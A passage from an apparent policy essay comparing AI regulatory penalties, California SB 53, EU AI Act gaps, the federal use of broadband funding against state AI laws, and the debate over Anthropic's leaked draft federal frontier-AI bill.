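| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine would matter little to a frontier developer. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at the same pace, which is enough to make a company reconsider a profitable shortcut.

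California's SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework binding. The company decides what to promise, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks the promise or makes a materially false statement about keeping it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Before SB 53, this dispute would have affected only OpenAI's reputation.

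SB 53 still lets a company rewrite its framework and drop old promises, as long as it publishes any significant change and explains the reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent this. Anthropic also publishes a separate compliance framework for California and has described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the state may be unable to enforce some of the company's best-known commitments.

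EU law gives companies less freedom because they can't remove a legal duty by rewriting their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to write and follow a safety framework as one way to show that they are meeting the AI Act's requirements, and the Commission can investigate whether they have done enough. Companies still have considerable influence over what the duties mean. Ansari cites Carey's criticism that the Act leaves private firms to define critical risks.

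The Act may also miss some dangerous models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk and so needs the strictest safeguards. Ansari argues that developers can get around such thresholds by using more computing power when the model answers a question. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally require 10²⁶ calculations in training might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer.

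The Act does not apply to AI systems that an organization sells or uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A developer that also sells its general-purpose model to European businesses would still have to meet the Act's requirements for that model. But the Act would not stop a defense ministry from using a system built on the model to select targets. The Act therefore addresses how companies build AI much better than it addresses the disputed uses that led to Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon.

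### Using broadband money against state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to use federal funding to discourage states from regulating AI. In a December 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025), the president told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with such laws would become ineligible for some of the money remaining in a $42 billion broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. Agencies also had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to other grants, including a requirement that states promise not to enforce their AI laws while receiving the money.

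The administration argues that 50 different sets of rules are especially hard for startups to follow, and that a single national standard would help American companies compete. This is a reasonable argument for Congress to pass a national law, but a weaker one for withholding broadband money, which Congress provided to connect homes and businesses to the internet.

Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to attach conditions to state funding. In 1987, it upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress wrote that condition into law, whereas the president would be adding one to money that Congress had already provided for another purpose.

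The broadband agency missed its March deadline for a notice on the AI condition. In June its head, Arielle Roth, told Congress that the agency had made "no final decision" and that the result would comply with the law (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September the agency opened part of the remaining funds, roughly $21 billion, to new broadband projects but left other uses for later guidance (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). On September 30 states were still waiting for that guidance, and a bipartisan group of senators was pressing the agency by letter to release it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

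States were increasingly regulating AI by June despite the threat, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Some states may have held back, but it would be difficult to identify laws that legislators decided not to propose.

A related dispute suggests that conditions can be hard to refuse when the sum is large. In November California accepted $1.4 billion in broadband money even though consumer advocates feared that the terms would effectively nullify its net neutrality law, which limits how internet providers treat online traffic. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reports that the state still wanted to enforce its rules. The terms did not concern AI laws, but California similarly had to weigh its own regulations against money for its residents.

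### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Congress could also override state AI laws directly, and a bill that Anthropic circulated in the fall of 2026 would have done so. The confidential draft, which Politico published on October 16, would have replaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but kept state child-safety and civil-rights laws. Anthropic had supported SB 53, one of the laws its draft would have overridden.

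Under the draft bill, outside evaluators would check developers' models and report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds resemble those in California's laws.

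Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI and require outside evaluation. But Anthropic's draft had no licensing or standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

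The procedure for blocking a model drew even stronger objections. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a court would decide whether to block a model "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking it might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Because the draft would also prevent states from suspending models over catastrophic risks, Calvin thought it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

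Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, since Lin had found that officials retaliated against its speech. A power to block models without first going to court could be used to retaliate against any developer that angered the administration. But this concern doesn't explain why the Commerce Department should be barred from setting standards for evaluators or defining what makes a model safe. Both restrictions would have made the law harder to update as AI improved, while states lost much of their power to fill the gaps.

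Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models escaping control and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company circulating a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept, so the missing safeguards matter.

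On December 7 Amodei acknowledged mistakes in the process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, so the draft is weak evidence of what he personally wanted. It still shows how much influence a developer can have before a bill is public. Amodei said some congressional offices had asked Anthropic, a company they might regulate, for legislative language, and outside critics learned the details only because someone leaked them.
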